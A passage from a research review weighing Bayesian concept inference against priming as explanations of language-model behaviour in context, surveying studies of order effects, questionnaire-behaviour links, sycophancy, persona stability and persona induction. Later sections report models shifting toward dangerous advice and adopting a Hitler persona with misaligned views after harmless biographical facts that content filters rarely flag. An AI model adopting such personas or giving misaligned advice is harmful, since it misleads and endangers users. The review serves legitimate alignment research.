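A more serious objection is that a good fit would not show that the model infers anything, because a priming account can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose the first matching answer adds 1 to the log-odds of another matching answer, the second adds 0.41, and the thirty-sixth adds only 0.08, with each contribution equal to the difference between successive square roots. The total after *N* answers is then the square root of *N*, as in the calculation above. Steering can shift the baseline as before, so this version of priming would fit all 725 averages equally well.

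In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used Bayes' rule to derive a formula for how performance improves with more examples. In experiments with GPT-2 models, it was as accurate as existing formulas. Its advantage is that its terms have a meaning, such as the prior probability of a task. But if formulas without such terms fit equally well, the fit is no reason to believe that the language model computes a prior.

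The persona experiments rule out the simplest kind of priming, in which the model copies the most frequent word, because "Yes" and "No" were equally common. For priming to produce the persona, answering "Yes" to one statement must make "No" to another more likely when both answers fit a narcissist. That requires some representation of narcissism, just as priming from money to medicine requires some representation of caution.

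To make progress, researchers need predictions that follow from Bayes' rule itself, whatever values the parameters take.

### Does the order of the evidence matter?

If the type of adviser is fixed and each answer depends only on that type, the order of the answers should not matter. Suppose the adviser in the example with a 2 per cent prior gives two safe answers and one risky one. Each safe answer multiplies the odds by 4 and the risky one divides them by 4, so the odds end at 4 to 49 in any order. Order does matter in the priming sum of the previous section, because influence fades with distance. There, the model recommends the drug 35 per cent of the time if the risky answer came last and 43 per cent if it came first.

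A model could pass this test without inferring concepts, since priming effects that add together and never fade have the same total in any order. Failing the test would be more informative, because it would rule out the simplest Bayesian account.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of this indifference called the martingale property, which means that a forecast should not change on average unless new information arrives. In the adviser example, suppose the model writes the next answer itself. It gives a safe answer 21 per cent of the time, which raises the probability it assigns to the very cautious adviser from 2 to 7.5 per cent. It gives a risky answer the other 79 per cent of the time, which lowers that probability to 0.5 per cent. The weighted average of the two outcomes is still 2 per cent.

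When a model has written all the earlier answers in a conversation, it can treat chance differences in those answers as evidence. This can make some conversations more cautious and others less so. Averaged over many conversations, though, a perfectly Bayesian model should not become more or less cautious as they go on.

Falck and colleagues gave models a series of coin flips and let them continue it, adding each generated flip to the context. They compared the results with a correct Bayesian calculation. The models, all now old, included Llama 2, Mistral and several versions of GPT. After 50 observed flips, most models stayed within the expected range when they generated another 25, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, the models fell outside that range more often.

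Most of the models also failed a version with numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed another in which short texts recorded whether patients had a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that the tests falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

The failures over long sequences are weaker evidence than those over short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22 per cent over 25 steps but 63 per cent over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short sequences, where accumulated errors are a less likely explanation for the failures.

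A model could also be doing Bayesian inference on the assumption that order matters. In the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues, each word depends on what came before it, so rearranging the text changes its probability. Order matters in real conversations too. An adviser who becomes more cautious over time has probably changed her mind, so a good inference would give more weight to her recent answers. The tests with coin flips avoid this difficulty only if the model recognises that the flips are independent.

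Order also affects performance on ordinary tasks. *Order Matters* (2025) compared how much accuracy varied when researchers reordered the examples in a prompt and when they chose different ones. In most models, the choice of examples mattered only slightly more than their order. In GPT-5 Nano, order mattered more, and accuracy typically varied by 2.3 percentage points when the order changed and by 2.0 when the examples changed.

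*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that as examples accumulate, their order matters less in classification tasks but more when the examples contain worked reasoning. Each worked solution may prepare the model for the next, as one chapter of a textbook prepares a reader for the next. If so, the examples are not independent pieces of evidence about one fixed concept.

### How far models are from Bayesian prediction

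Defenders of the Bayesian account have replied that a model can break Bayesian rules slightly and still predict almost as well as one that follows them. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured the effect of these violations as the average number of extra bits needed to record the next symbol using the model's probabilities instead of the Bayesian ones. Recording the result of a fair coin flip takes one bit.

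After 256 random symbols, Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights had an excess prediction loss of 0.020 and 0.011 bits, respectively, with two possible symbols, and 0.039 and 0.022 bits with four. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps any symbol from having a probability near zero.

But after 256 symbols, almost any sensible method of counting gives the same prediction. A comparison after only a few symbols is more informative, because a Bayesian predictor still gives some probability to symbols that have not appeared, while one that uses only the observed frequencies gives them none. After four symbols in the four-symbol task, the 7-billion-parameter model was closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the simple frequencies by 0.76 bits. It was still about 0.12 bits from the Bayesian prediction, even after Chlon and colleagues averaged its predictions over different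 orders. So the model behaved more like a Bayesian than a simple counter, but it was least accurate after few symbols, when the two methods differ most.

Chlon and colleagues also looked for the source of the order effects. Transformers need some way to mark each token's position in the text. When they reset these position markers at the start of every example, the variation due to order fell by a factor of about 21. In a control task where the first example mattered, the same change made predictions much worse. Order did not affect the outputs of small networks trained without position markers, apart from rounding errors.

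The order effects may therefore be better evidence of how transformers process text than of whether they infer concepts. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) supports this interpretation. In that work, a transformer trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions became almost insensitive to the order of its data, although its design did not guarantee this.

Chlon and colleagues next tested whether the Qwen model's predictions depend on how many times each symbol has appeared. They ran the model on two sequences with different counts and copied a small part of its activations from one run into the other. In the binary task, this restored 85 to 88 per cent of the difference between the two predictions. Copying a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The model evidently keeps something like a running count and uses it in its predictions.

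For a simple coin, the counts of heads and tails are all that a Bayesian needs, and also all that a priming model needs if it adds up a push from each flip and the pushes do not fade. The experiment therefore shows that the language model tracks its evidence accurately, but not that it infers a hidden cause from it.

Another defence of the Bayesian account is that models start with wrong priors, but this cannot explain the failures that Falck and colleagues found. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often start with a mistaken expectation about a coin and then update it roughly as Bayes' rule requires. They attribute most of the remaining errors to the starting point. But a wrong prior would not by itself violate the martingale property, because a Bayesian with a bad prior should still not change its forecast without new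 information.

These results count against an exact Bayesian account, in which order never matters, but leave room for an approximate one. Approximate Bayesian inference and a well-tuned priming mechanism can lead to nearly the same predictions about coins, so the evidence on either side of this dispute doesn't settle whether models infer concepts or are primed.

### Inferring a concept without using it

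In the mixture formula, a model must estimate the hidden concept and then use that estimate to predict something else. Coin flips barely test this second step. In the adviser example, the model has to predict "she will recommend the drug" from "this adviser is very cautious".

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested the two steps separately over many turns of conversation. They used seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In one task, the researchers gave the model descriptions of four types of film viewer and then showed it 50 ratings by a new user, one at a time. They replaced the film titles with neutral labels so that the model could not use information about the films from its training. They asked it which type the user was and how the user would rate another film.

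They scored both answers by their distance from the correct Bayesian probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is complete disagreement.

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the user, but their rating predictions were further from the Bayesian prediction. Some gap is expected because the models had only each type's average rating for each film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full range of ratings. This difference in information cannot explain why the gap grew with model size. Overconfidence might explain it, since larger models in a separate coin task often made predictions too close to 0 or 100 per cent.

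Samanta and colleagues then added the model's best guess about the user's type to the question. For some models this improved the predicted rating, though the gains were modest and uneven. This suggests that those models had not been fully using their guess, since adding it to the question should otherwise have made little difference.

A medical task gave a similar result. A simulated patient described symptoms accurately or misleadingly, for example by exaggerating them or playing them down, and the model had to judge how urgent the case was. As the conversation went on, the best models came to assign about 80 per cent probability to the patient's true style, but their errors about urgency stayed roughly the same. Stating the inferred style in the question reduced those errors for several of the medium and large models.

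These models could identify a hidden cause when asked about it but still make little use of it in their next prediction. Asking a model what kind of adviser has been speaking is therefore a poor test of concept inference. The model might correctly describe the adviser as very cautious but base its medical recommendation mostly on something else, such as the wording of the earlier answers.

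## Does consistency survive when a new session begins?

A habit that returns in a new session must come from the weights or from text that both sessions contain. To test whether habits carry over, researchers usually give a model a questionnaire in one session and a task in another, then check whether the answers predict what the model does in the task.

### Personality scores and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' answers to personality questionnaires mostly do not predict their behaviour on separate tasks. Twelve instruction-tuned models, ranging from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, filled in the Big Five inventory and a questionnaire about self-control. They separately did tasks on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and social bias. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a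 trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Instructions changed the models' questionnaire answers more easily than their behaviour. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models rated themselves much more agreeable but yielded to other people's opinions roughly as often as before.

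The scores may have failed to predict what the models did because broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people, or because the models could not see their questionnaire answers while they did the tasks. The June 2026 study by Kocielnik and colleagues, which compared broad traits with stated intentions, varied both factors. It came from the same team, with one new member.

### Four tasks and two questionnaires

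The study covered eleven instruction-tuned models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1. Most came out between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, and their developers have since released newer models. Each model did four tasks adapted from experiments on people.

- **Risk-taking.** In a card game, the model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn a reward and bad cards carry a penalty, so turning over more cards is riskier.
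- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again alongside someone else's conflicting opinion. The score is how often the model changes its answer.
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then reviews each answer and rates its confidence again. The researchers measured how well the confidence matched the model's accuracy and how much it changed.
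- **Implicit bias.** The model pairs words associated with two social groups, such as typically Black and typically white names, with words such as "good" and "bad". The score measures how closely the pairings follow stereotypes.

The Big Five inventory has 44 items and was the same for every task. The questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior is instead about a particular way of doing the task, which the researchers call a policy. Its four parts cover the model's attitude to the policy, whether the model feels that others expect it to follow the policy, whether it feels able to do so, and whether it intends to.

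Each task had two policies, and the model rated one per run. For sycophancy, the policies were to judge independently and to defer when uncertain. For the card game, they were to avoid losses and to seek gains. For implicit bias, they were to categorise without bias and to go by fast intuition. For honesty, they were to keep confidence accurate and to keep it stable, which are not opposites, so the honesty results are harder to interpret.

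In same-session runs, the task followed the questionnaire in one conversation, and nothing told the model to act consistently with its answers. In separate-session runs, the task began a new conversation. The researchers repeated everything with 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. The three system prompts were a blank prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." and "Respond to instructions."

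Kocielnik and colleagues correlated each model's ratings of a policy with how closely its behaviour matched that policy. The first two columns of figures below give the average correlations. The last column compares behaviour in the two kinds of session, leaving out the questionnaire answers.

| Task | Ratings and behaviour, same session | Ratings and behaviour, separate sessions | Behaviour in one kind of session and the other |
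|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

The link for sycophancy disappeared in separate sessions. The link for honesty weakened but survived, and the changes for risk-taking and implicit bias were small enough to be due to chance. Broad trait scores from the Big Five inventory predicted almost nothing in separate sessions and did no better when they were in the model's context. Separating the sessions therefore cannot fully explain the failure in 2025.

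Questionnaire ratings of sycophancy correlated at 0.59 between the two kinds of session, so unstable answers do not explain the loss for sycophancy. The correlation was 0.81 for honesty and 0.52 for implicit bias. It was only 0.23 for risk-taking, and a rating that unstable cannot predict much in any session.

Individual models also differed widely from the averages. When the researchers pooled the tasks, only two models kept a reliably positive correlation in separate sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3 235B had the largest drop, from 0.72 to −0.14, yet its correlation on honesty alone was still 0.95 in separate sessions. Qwen3 235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B account for most of the honesty correlation that remained in separate sessions, since seven of the other eight models were at 0.15 or below.

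### What the correlations leave out

The −0.02 for sycophancy comes from comparing behaviour after a questionnaire with behaviour without one, so it does not show that models behave unpredictably from one new session to the next. A model could act differently in those two situations and still do the same thing in every new session.

Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 seem to have reversed their behaviour when a new session began. In the same session as a questionnaire about judging independently, they almost never gave way to the conflicting opinion. In a new session, they gave way in roughly three-quarters or more of the dilemmas. Their behaviour in the two kinds of session correlated at about −0.9, so the change was not random variation.

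Across separate sessions, the correlation between ratings and behaviour for sycophancy was −0.07, so stated intentions did not show, on average, which way a model would lean in a new session. The task in the new session mentioned no policy, so the same behaviour apparently counted towards both policies. Suppose a model rates judging independently 6 out of 7 and deferring 3 out of 7, then defers in 90 per cent of dilemmas. Its behaviour matches the policy it prefers 10 per cent of the time and the other policy 90 per cent of the time, so its correlation is negative. A second model with the same ratings that defers in only 10 per cent of dilemmas has a positive correlation. The two correlations average about zero, even though both models may be perfectly steady.

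The negative correlations for implicit bias may have an equally simple cause. Suppose a model endorses unbiased categorisation but gives equally stereotyped answers whichever policy it has rated. Its behaviour is then a poor match for the policy it prefers and a good match for the other, so the correlation is negative. Behaviour in this task did barely change between sessions. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the negative correlations to findings about people who try hard to suppress a bias and show more of it as a result, but the simpler explanation doesn't require any effort to suppress the bias.

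A further analysis by the same researchers helps to separate these possibilities. They matched runs that differed only in which policy the questionnaire described, and tested whether larger changes in a model's stated intentions went with larger changes in its behaviour. The correlation between the two changes was only 0.16 for implicit bias and −0.02 for sycophancy. The questionnaire did affect how often models gave way, but the size of that effect did not depend on how much their stated intentions had changed. For risk-taking the correlation was 0.46, the study's best evidence that a model's self-reports are tied to its behaviour, although risk-taking had the weakest same-session correlation in the table. The researchers warn against using this analysis for honesty, because the two honesty policies are not opposites.

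### Assigned personas

The 27 combinations of settings differ in temperature, seed and a few words of system prompt, which give the model little identity to maintain between sessions. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the study with 30 character descriptions and put each one in the system prompt of both sessions.

The descriptions made self-reports more consistent. The correlation between a model's stated intentions across the two kinds of session rose from 0.53 to 0.67, and for openness, one of the Big Five traits, it rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But the descriptions didn't create a positive link between ratings and behaviour in separate sessions for any model that had lacked one. In the two models that already had such a link, it weakened, from 0.65 to 0.40 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.66 to 0.50 in Llama 3.3 70B.

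The steadier self-reports are not surprising, since the model read the same description each time. More interestingly, the descriptions weakened the link between self-reports and behaviour where it existed and created none elsewhere. If a model infers a persona and acts on it, the persona should shape its behaviour as well as its answers about itself. However, the researchers chose the descriptions for variety rather than relevance to the tasks, and a character's job or interests may imply nothing about how readily that character gives way in an argument.

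The instruction to be agreeable in the 2025 study is a more direct test, because agreeable people tend to conform. It also changed the models' self-reports but barely changed their sycophancy. Samanta and colleagues found a similar pattern with film ratings, where models could identify a type of user but made little use of that information when predicting the next rating. Either the models in the 2025 study did not apply the persona to the dilemmas, or their training on how to handle disagreement outweighed it.

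### Why the loss for sycophancy fits both accounts

Kocielnik and colleagues offer two explanations for a match between a model's self-report and its behaviour. One is common-cause coupling, which comes from the weights, and the other is within-session priming, which needs the self-report in the context window. For sycophancy, the match disappears when self-report and behaviour are measured in separate sessions, and they conclude that this is direct evidence of priming.

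If the consistency disappears in a new session, that is good evidence that the behaviour depended on the context. But concept inference depends on the context as much as priming does. Removing the questionnaire removes both the prime and the evidence from which a model could have inferred what kind of speaker it is.

The cautious adviser example shows why the test cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Suppose the user asks the question about surgery in a new session, without the three answers about money. On the priming account, nothing now pushes the model towards caution, and with the toy model's invented values it recommends the drug 30 per cent of the time instead of 59. On the concept-inference account, the probability that the adviser is a cautious type returns from 75 per cent to its starting value of 10, so caution falls here too, for similar reasons.

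A new session can test whether the weights are enough on their own. They are for implicit bias, which hardly changed when the questionnaire was removed and is unlikely to have come from system prompts as short as "Respond to instructions." Most of the link for honesty also survived, at least in three models. But a habit that the weights sustain need not belong to a persona. Stereotyped word pairings, for example, could come from simple associations in the training text.

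The researchers offer one more argument for their division of the tasks. They divided how far the choice of policy shifted the ratings by how far it shifted the behaviour. The ratio was 0.12 for sycophancy, 0.56 for risk-taking, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for implicit bias. Ranking the tasks by the strength of the link in separate sessions, ignoring its sign, gives the same order. With four tasks, that would happen by chance once in 24 times. The match is also close to what one would expect on any account, because behaviour that changes a lot with the questionnaire is likely to change when the questionnaire is gone.

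### Questions and answers disappeared together

A second problem is that the new session removed both the model's ratings and the text of the questionnaire, which described a policy and asked about it several times. The researchers observe that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it. If so, the description may have worked like a mild instruction, and the model's own answers may have contributed nothing.

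The matched runs suggest the same for sycophancy, since the size of the change in stated intentions did not affect the size of the change in behaviour. To settle this, researchers would need to run some sessions that remove only the answers and others that remove only the questions.

The average behaviour after each questionnaire gives some further clues.

| Text before the task | Dilemmas in which models gave way | Cards turned over, out of 32 |
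|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire about judging independently, or about avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, or about seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five inventory | 17% | 13.2 |
| No questionnaire | 55% | 8.9 |

In the card game, the questionnaire about seeking gains more than doubled the number of cards, while the one about avoiding losses made little difference. The models were already cautious by default, so the second questionnaire had less room to change their behaviour. If the models adopted the policy in each questionnaire, that would explain both results.

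The sycophancy results can't be explained by the models simply adopting whatever policy they had read about. If they were doing that, they should have given way more often after a questionnaire about deferring than the 55 per cent recorded with no questionnaire, but they gave way less often. They also gave way much less often after the Big Five inventory, which mentions no policy and has nothing to do with the dilemmas.

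Filling in a questionnaire seems to have made the models firmer. On a priming account, rating its own views dozens of times could make a model more likely to express a view of its own in the next answer. On an inference account, a conversation that opens with a personality test is evidence that the speaker has settled opinions or that an examiner is watching. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the answers make traits and values more prominent and that the model then responds to them, which is compatible with either account.

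The researchers are more careful in their discussion of limitations than in their main results. They write that for sycophancy, comparing the two kinds of session mixes up a shared internal state with priming, and that they "cannot fully disentangle the two without access to internal representations". Many of the models in the study are available only through their developers' servers, which do not expose activations. Even without that access, varying the questions and answers separately would narrow the possibilities.

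### Consistency between questionnaire items

A questionnaire is like a short conversation, in which earlier items can affect the answers to later ones. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues studied this in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, using a set of tests called PERSIST. They gave models the Big Five inventory and a 27-item questionnaire about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, one item at a time. In one set of runs, they shuffled the items into 250 different orders.

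At temperature 0, the model always chose the most likely token, so repeated runs should have given nearly identical answers. Yet changing only the order of the items could cause large shifts in the trait scores. Even in the largest open models, with more than 400 billion weights, answers to a single item had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Item order could not have mattered if each item had started a new session, so this variation must come from the items and answers the model had already seen.

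Tosato and colleagues measured the effect of the earlier conversation directly by rewording the items and comparing runs that kept the history with runs that presented each item on its own. Keeping the history made the answers much more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion weights, but less variable in the four larger models.

One possible reason is that larger models gave steadier answers from the start. Early answers that are similar in every run pull later ones in the same direction, whereas early answers that vary with the wording of the items can make the runs diverge further. Both priming and concept inference would let early answers influence later ones, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. It shows only that seeing its earlier answers can make a model either more or less consistent across sessions.

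The test covers only questionnaire answers, and the finding for larger models is based on only four models. The results also don't fit easily with the sum in the priming account, because nothing in that sum changes with model size unless the push does.

### Personas in separate and long conversations

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable conclusion about stability. In December 2025, the team tested seven models, most of them recent at the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The personas were adults with high, moderate or low symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and a fourth condition used no persona.

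In each of 3,473 separate conversations, a model described a typical workday and completed a 12-item ADHD questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro then each rated all the descriptions, including their own, without seeing the persona instructions. As a check, five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with the models'.

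The persona accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in both kinds of score. After also allowing for differences between models and prompt versions, only about 7 per cent of the variation was between conversations.

These results seem to contradict PERSIST because the two studies measured different things. A standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 7.5 per cent of the range. Averaging twelve items with independent errors of that size would reduce it to about 2 per cent, so a total score can be steady even when single answers vary. More importantly, every conversation with a persona began with a description of it, so the separate conversations shared the text that mattered most, as in the persona runs of Kocielnik and colleagues. The stability shows that models respond to the same description in much the same way each time.

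The conversations without a persona are a better test of what the weights contribute. On the questionnaire, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 17.9 over 50 conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.9. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 7.9, with a standard deviation of 6.3. Some models, but not all, therefore describe themselves in nearly the same way each time without help from the context.

A model's self-description can be consistent across sessions and still be a poor guide to its behaviour. Across all seven models, the average self-report without a persona was 14.7, not far below the 18.5 for the moderate persona. But the raters gave the workday descriptions only 2.2, close to no symptoms. A model that reports moderate inattention in every new session and then describes an orderly day is consistent in both its self-reports and its behaviour, but its self-reports do not match its behaviour.

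The researchers also ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each, in which a language model playing a neutral partner asked simple questions. Self-reports for the high-symptom persona stayed at about 28 from the sixth turn to the last, while the raters' scores fell from 17.5 to 14.0. For the moderate persona, the self-reports stayed at 16.8 and the raters' scores fell from 13.2 to 10.8. The persona instructions were in the model's context window whenever it completed the questionnaire, so it could answer from them regardless of what it had said in the conversation.

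Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues mention other reasons why the ratings might have fallen. The conversation may have moved to topics where symptoms rarely show, the neutral partner gave the model little to react to, and raters may judge longer texts differently. About 5 per cent of the variation in both kinds of score came from lasting differences between conversations with the same persona, model and prompt. The weights and the persona description were the same in these conversations, so they cannot explain the differences. Chance events early in a conversation could explain them if later answers build on those events, but a hidden variable with its own value in each session would produce the same pattern.

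## Can a model pick up a persona from answers unrelated to the test?

In most of the experiments so far, the earlier text shared something obvious with the later behaviour, such as a sentence structure, statements about the same trait, or a description of how to do the task. If text without such a link still changes a model's behaviour, that is stronger evidence for concept inference, because the text contains little that the model could copy.

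Suppose the user in the adviser example asks about flowers and music before she asks about surgery. The toy priming formula multiplies each push by the similarity of the two acts. If the similarity is 0.02 instead of 0.5, three earlier answers add about 0.05 to the log-odds, which raises the model's chance of recommending the drug from 30 to 31 per cent. In the concept-inference account, similarity doesn't matter. If cautious people preferred tulips to orchids, a preference for tulips would be evidence of a cautious adviser and would make the model more likely to recommend the drug.

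### Answers to nonsense questions

Feng and Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, tested an extreme version of this idea. The only clue to the persona was a list of "Yes" and "No" answers to nonsensical questions about everyday objects and animals doing impossible things. Later questions asked for advice in areas such as medicine, finance and sport. The experiment used Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.1 8B, with their weights unchanged, and had four steps.

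1. They instructed the model to play a persona that gave either dangerous advice in one area or safe advice. The model answered safety-related questions in that role.
2. With the instruction and the advice still in the context window, they asked the nonsense questions and recorded how strongly the model leaned towards "Yes" or "No".
3. They kept the questions on which the two personas differed most. To each question they attached the answer that one persona was relatively more likely to give than the other.
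4. They put these questions and answers into a new context, without the instruction or the advice, and tested the model on safety-related questions.

The lists for the dangerous and safe personas contained the same questions and differed only in the answers. The researchers also used lists with random answers. They measured the probabilities the model assigned to safe and dangerous replies that the two personas had written earlier, and compared the difference between these probabilities with the difference that random answers produced.

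With Mistral, the lists shifted the probabilities towards the kind of advice that the original persona gave. A list from a persona that was careless about one area also shifted advice in other areas, and advice about sport always shifted the most. The answers seem to have carried a general tendency more than one specific to a topic.

It is hard to tell whether a user would notice the change, because Radmard's (2025) summary of the work gives the direction of the shifts but not their size. The shifts are in the probability of prepared replies, not in how often the model gives dangerous advice. The third step also amplifies the signal. Suppose the dangerous persona would answer "Yes" to a question 30 per cent of the time and the safe persona 20 per cent. The dangerous list then contains "Yes", although both personas would usually say "No". By Bayes' rule, that answer multiplies the odds of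 the dangerous persona by 1.5, and ten such answers by about 58. An ordinary conversation would rarely contain such one-sided evidence.

*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* presents the matched questions as a way to rule out "token entanglement", a proposed explanation for how a model can acquire traits from another model's seemingly meaningless output. In this account, training links unrelated tokens, so making one more probable also makes the other more probable. Links between the words in the nonsense questions and dangerous advice can't explain the difference here, because both lists contain those words.

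But the words "Yes" and "No" could themselves prime the model. If the safe persona answered "No" more often, the many "No"s in its list might make a model more inclined to refuse or warn. This would also explain why the effect spread so easily between subjects. Random answers do not control for this kind of priming, but lists with equal numbers of each answer would, as in the persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues.

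### Results that did not follow the persona

Feng and Radmard also removed the persona instruction before asking the nonsense questions, but left the dangerous advice in the context. With Mistral, this consistently reversed the effect, so a list of answers collected after dangerous advice made later advice safer. Radmard suggests that the model may have adopted a "defensive" persona in response to dangerous advice that nothing in the context explained, and that its answers carried this defensiveness into the new context.

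The reversal is hard to explain by simple priming, since dangerous advice should make more dangerous advice likely. However, Radmard proposed the defensive persona only after seeing the result. If the concept-inference account can explain a shift in either direction by naming a suitable persona, neither direction tests it well. An independent sign of defensiveness, such as more warnings in the model's replies to harmless questions, would make the explanation more convincing.

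The results for Llama were less consistent. None of the lists shifted its financial advice, and even the list collected after financial advice had more influence on other subjects. Only the list collected after medical advice reliably shifted every category. Removing the persona instruction had reversed the effect for sport in Mistral, but in Llama it made the sport list better at shifting advice about sport.

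The researchers also found a direction in the models' activations that separated an instruction to be aligned from an instruction to be deceptively misaligned. In later layers, the lists shifted activations along this direction much as they shifted behaviour. In earlier layers, the shift often had the opposite sign, and the final sign appeared only at about the fourteenth layer. The agreement in later layers suggests that a list of answers and an explicit instruction affect some of the same internal mechanisms, but the researchers have no explanation for the earlier layers.

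### From harmless facts to a dictator's opinions

It is unclear why any persona would answer nonsense questions in a particular way. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used evidence that is easier to interpret. They filled the context with question-and-answer pairs in which the speaker gave true, harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, daily habits and taste in music. No single fact identified him, and none was about politics or morals.

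They then asked a new question and varied the number of facts before it. Five questions were about identity, such as the speaker's name and parents. Five open questions were about values, such as the speaker's views on gender roles and what they would do with absolute power. The researchers asked each question 20 times for every number of facts, each time in a separate conversation, which gave 100 answers of each kind. GPT-4o mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the values answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

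Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler in half of its answers after about 6 facts and in nearly all of them after 15. The rise followed an S-shaped curve that fits the belief formula of Bigelow and colleagues. The alignment score on the five open questions fell from about 92 to 53, at about the same number of facts as identification with Hitler rose. Berczi and colleagues also report a score of 20 to 30 for this model after 32 facts but don't explain how it relates to the 53, so the size of the full drop is uncertain.

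None of the open questions are about birthplaces or music, but some are about power, and Hitler is well known for how he used it. A broader set of 38 questions, which also covered daily life, science, ethics and AI, is a better guide to how far the persona spreads. The score was about 74 on that set, compared with about 91 on the open questions, partly because the persona hardly affected the answers to many of the questions about AI and society.

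Other models followed the same pattern to different degrees. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler at most about 90 per cent of the time, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant.

Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the work to nine personas and thirteen models in a full paper. It took 3 to 10 facts for a model to adopt the identity in more than half of its answers. Models fully adopted harmless figures with almost no misalignment, while those that adopted harmful figures expressed the figures' characteristic views on unrelated questions in up to 80 per cent of cases. The misbehaviour therefore depends on whom the facts describe, and a long list of personal facts does not cause it merely by distracting the model from its training.

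The facts also contain little harmful language for a model to copy. Content filters flagged 3 per cent of the prompts that used biographical facts, compared with 24 to 33 per cent of those that directly told the model to be the same person.

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues found that narrow examples in the context could make models from four families give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Unlike the earlier answers in the biographical experiments, these examples showed bad behaviour themselves. Priming explains this result more easily, because it only has to spread bad behaviour from one subject to another.

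### Where no persona appeared

Berczi and colleagues took their materials from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, which studies how fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the examples. Three of its datasets, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, produced essentially no change of persona when Berczi and colleagues put them in the context window, even with 90 examples.

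Facts seem able to lead a model to a persona only if its training data contain a coherent, widely described persona that fits them. Biographical facts about a famous person meet that condition, but a list of dishes or birds meets it less clearly. In Bayesian terms, a broad concept has to explain all the examples better than a narrow one, such as "answer with the name of a bird".

This explanation cannot fully account for the bird result. In the original study, fine-tuning on archaic bird names made a model behave like someone living in the nineteenth century, so a suitable persona must have been available to that model. Perhaps each name is weak evidence, and fine-tuning combines that evidence more effectively than a single reading does. The failure is also a problem for priming, since we might expect dozens of old-fashioned names to make other old-fashioned language more likely.

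In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied the same method to 15 figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and five generic types such as a Victorian spiritualist. On average, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the identity in 10 per cent of answers after 6 facts, 25 per cent after 10, and 50 per cent after 32. The rate was 80 to 100 per cent for famous figures and zero for some obscure ones. This supports the view that the persona must already be prominent in the training data, although generic types also have no well-known name for the model to give.

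Another test used the robot from the *Terminator* films, which is a killer in the first film, set in 1984, and a protector in the second, set in 1995. With facts about the character and the year 1984 in the context, about 30 per cent of Llama's answers were evil after 32 facts. GPT-4.1 reached about 44 per cent after a single fact and later levelled off at 70 to 79 per cent. With the year 1995, both models stayed between about 2 and 8 per cent. GPT-4.1 had been harder than Llama to get to adopt the Hitler persona, so how easily a model changes depends on the combination of model and persona.

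### Inferring a character and playing it

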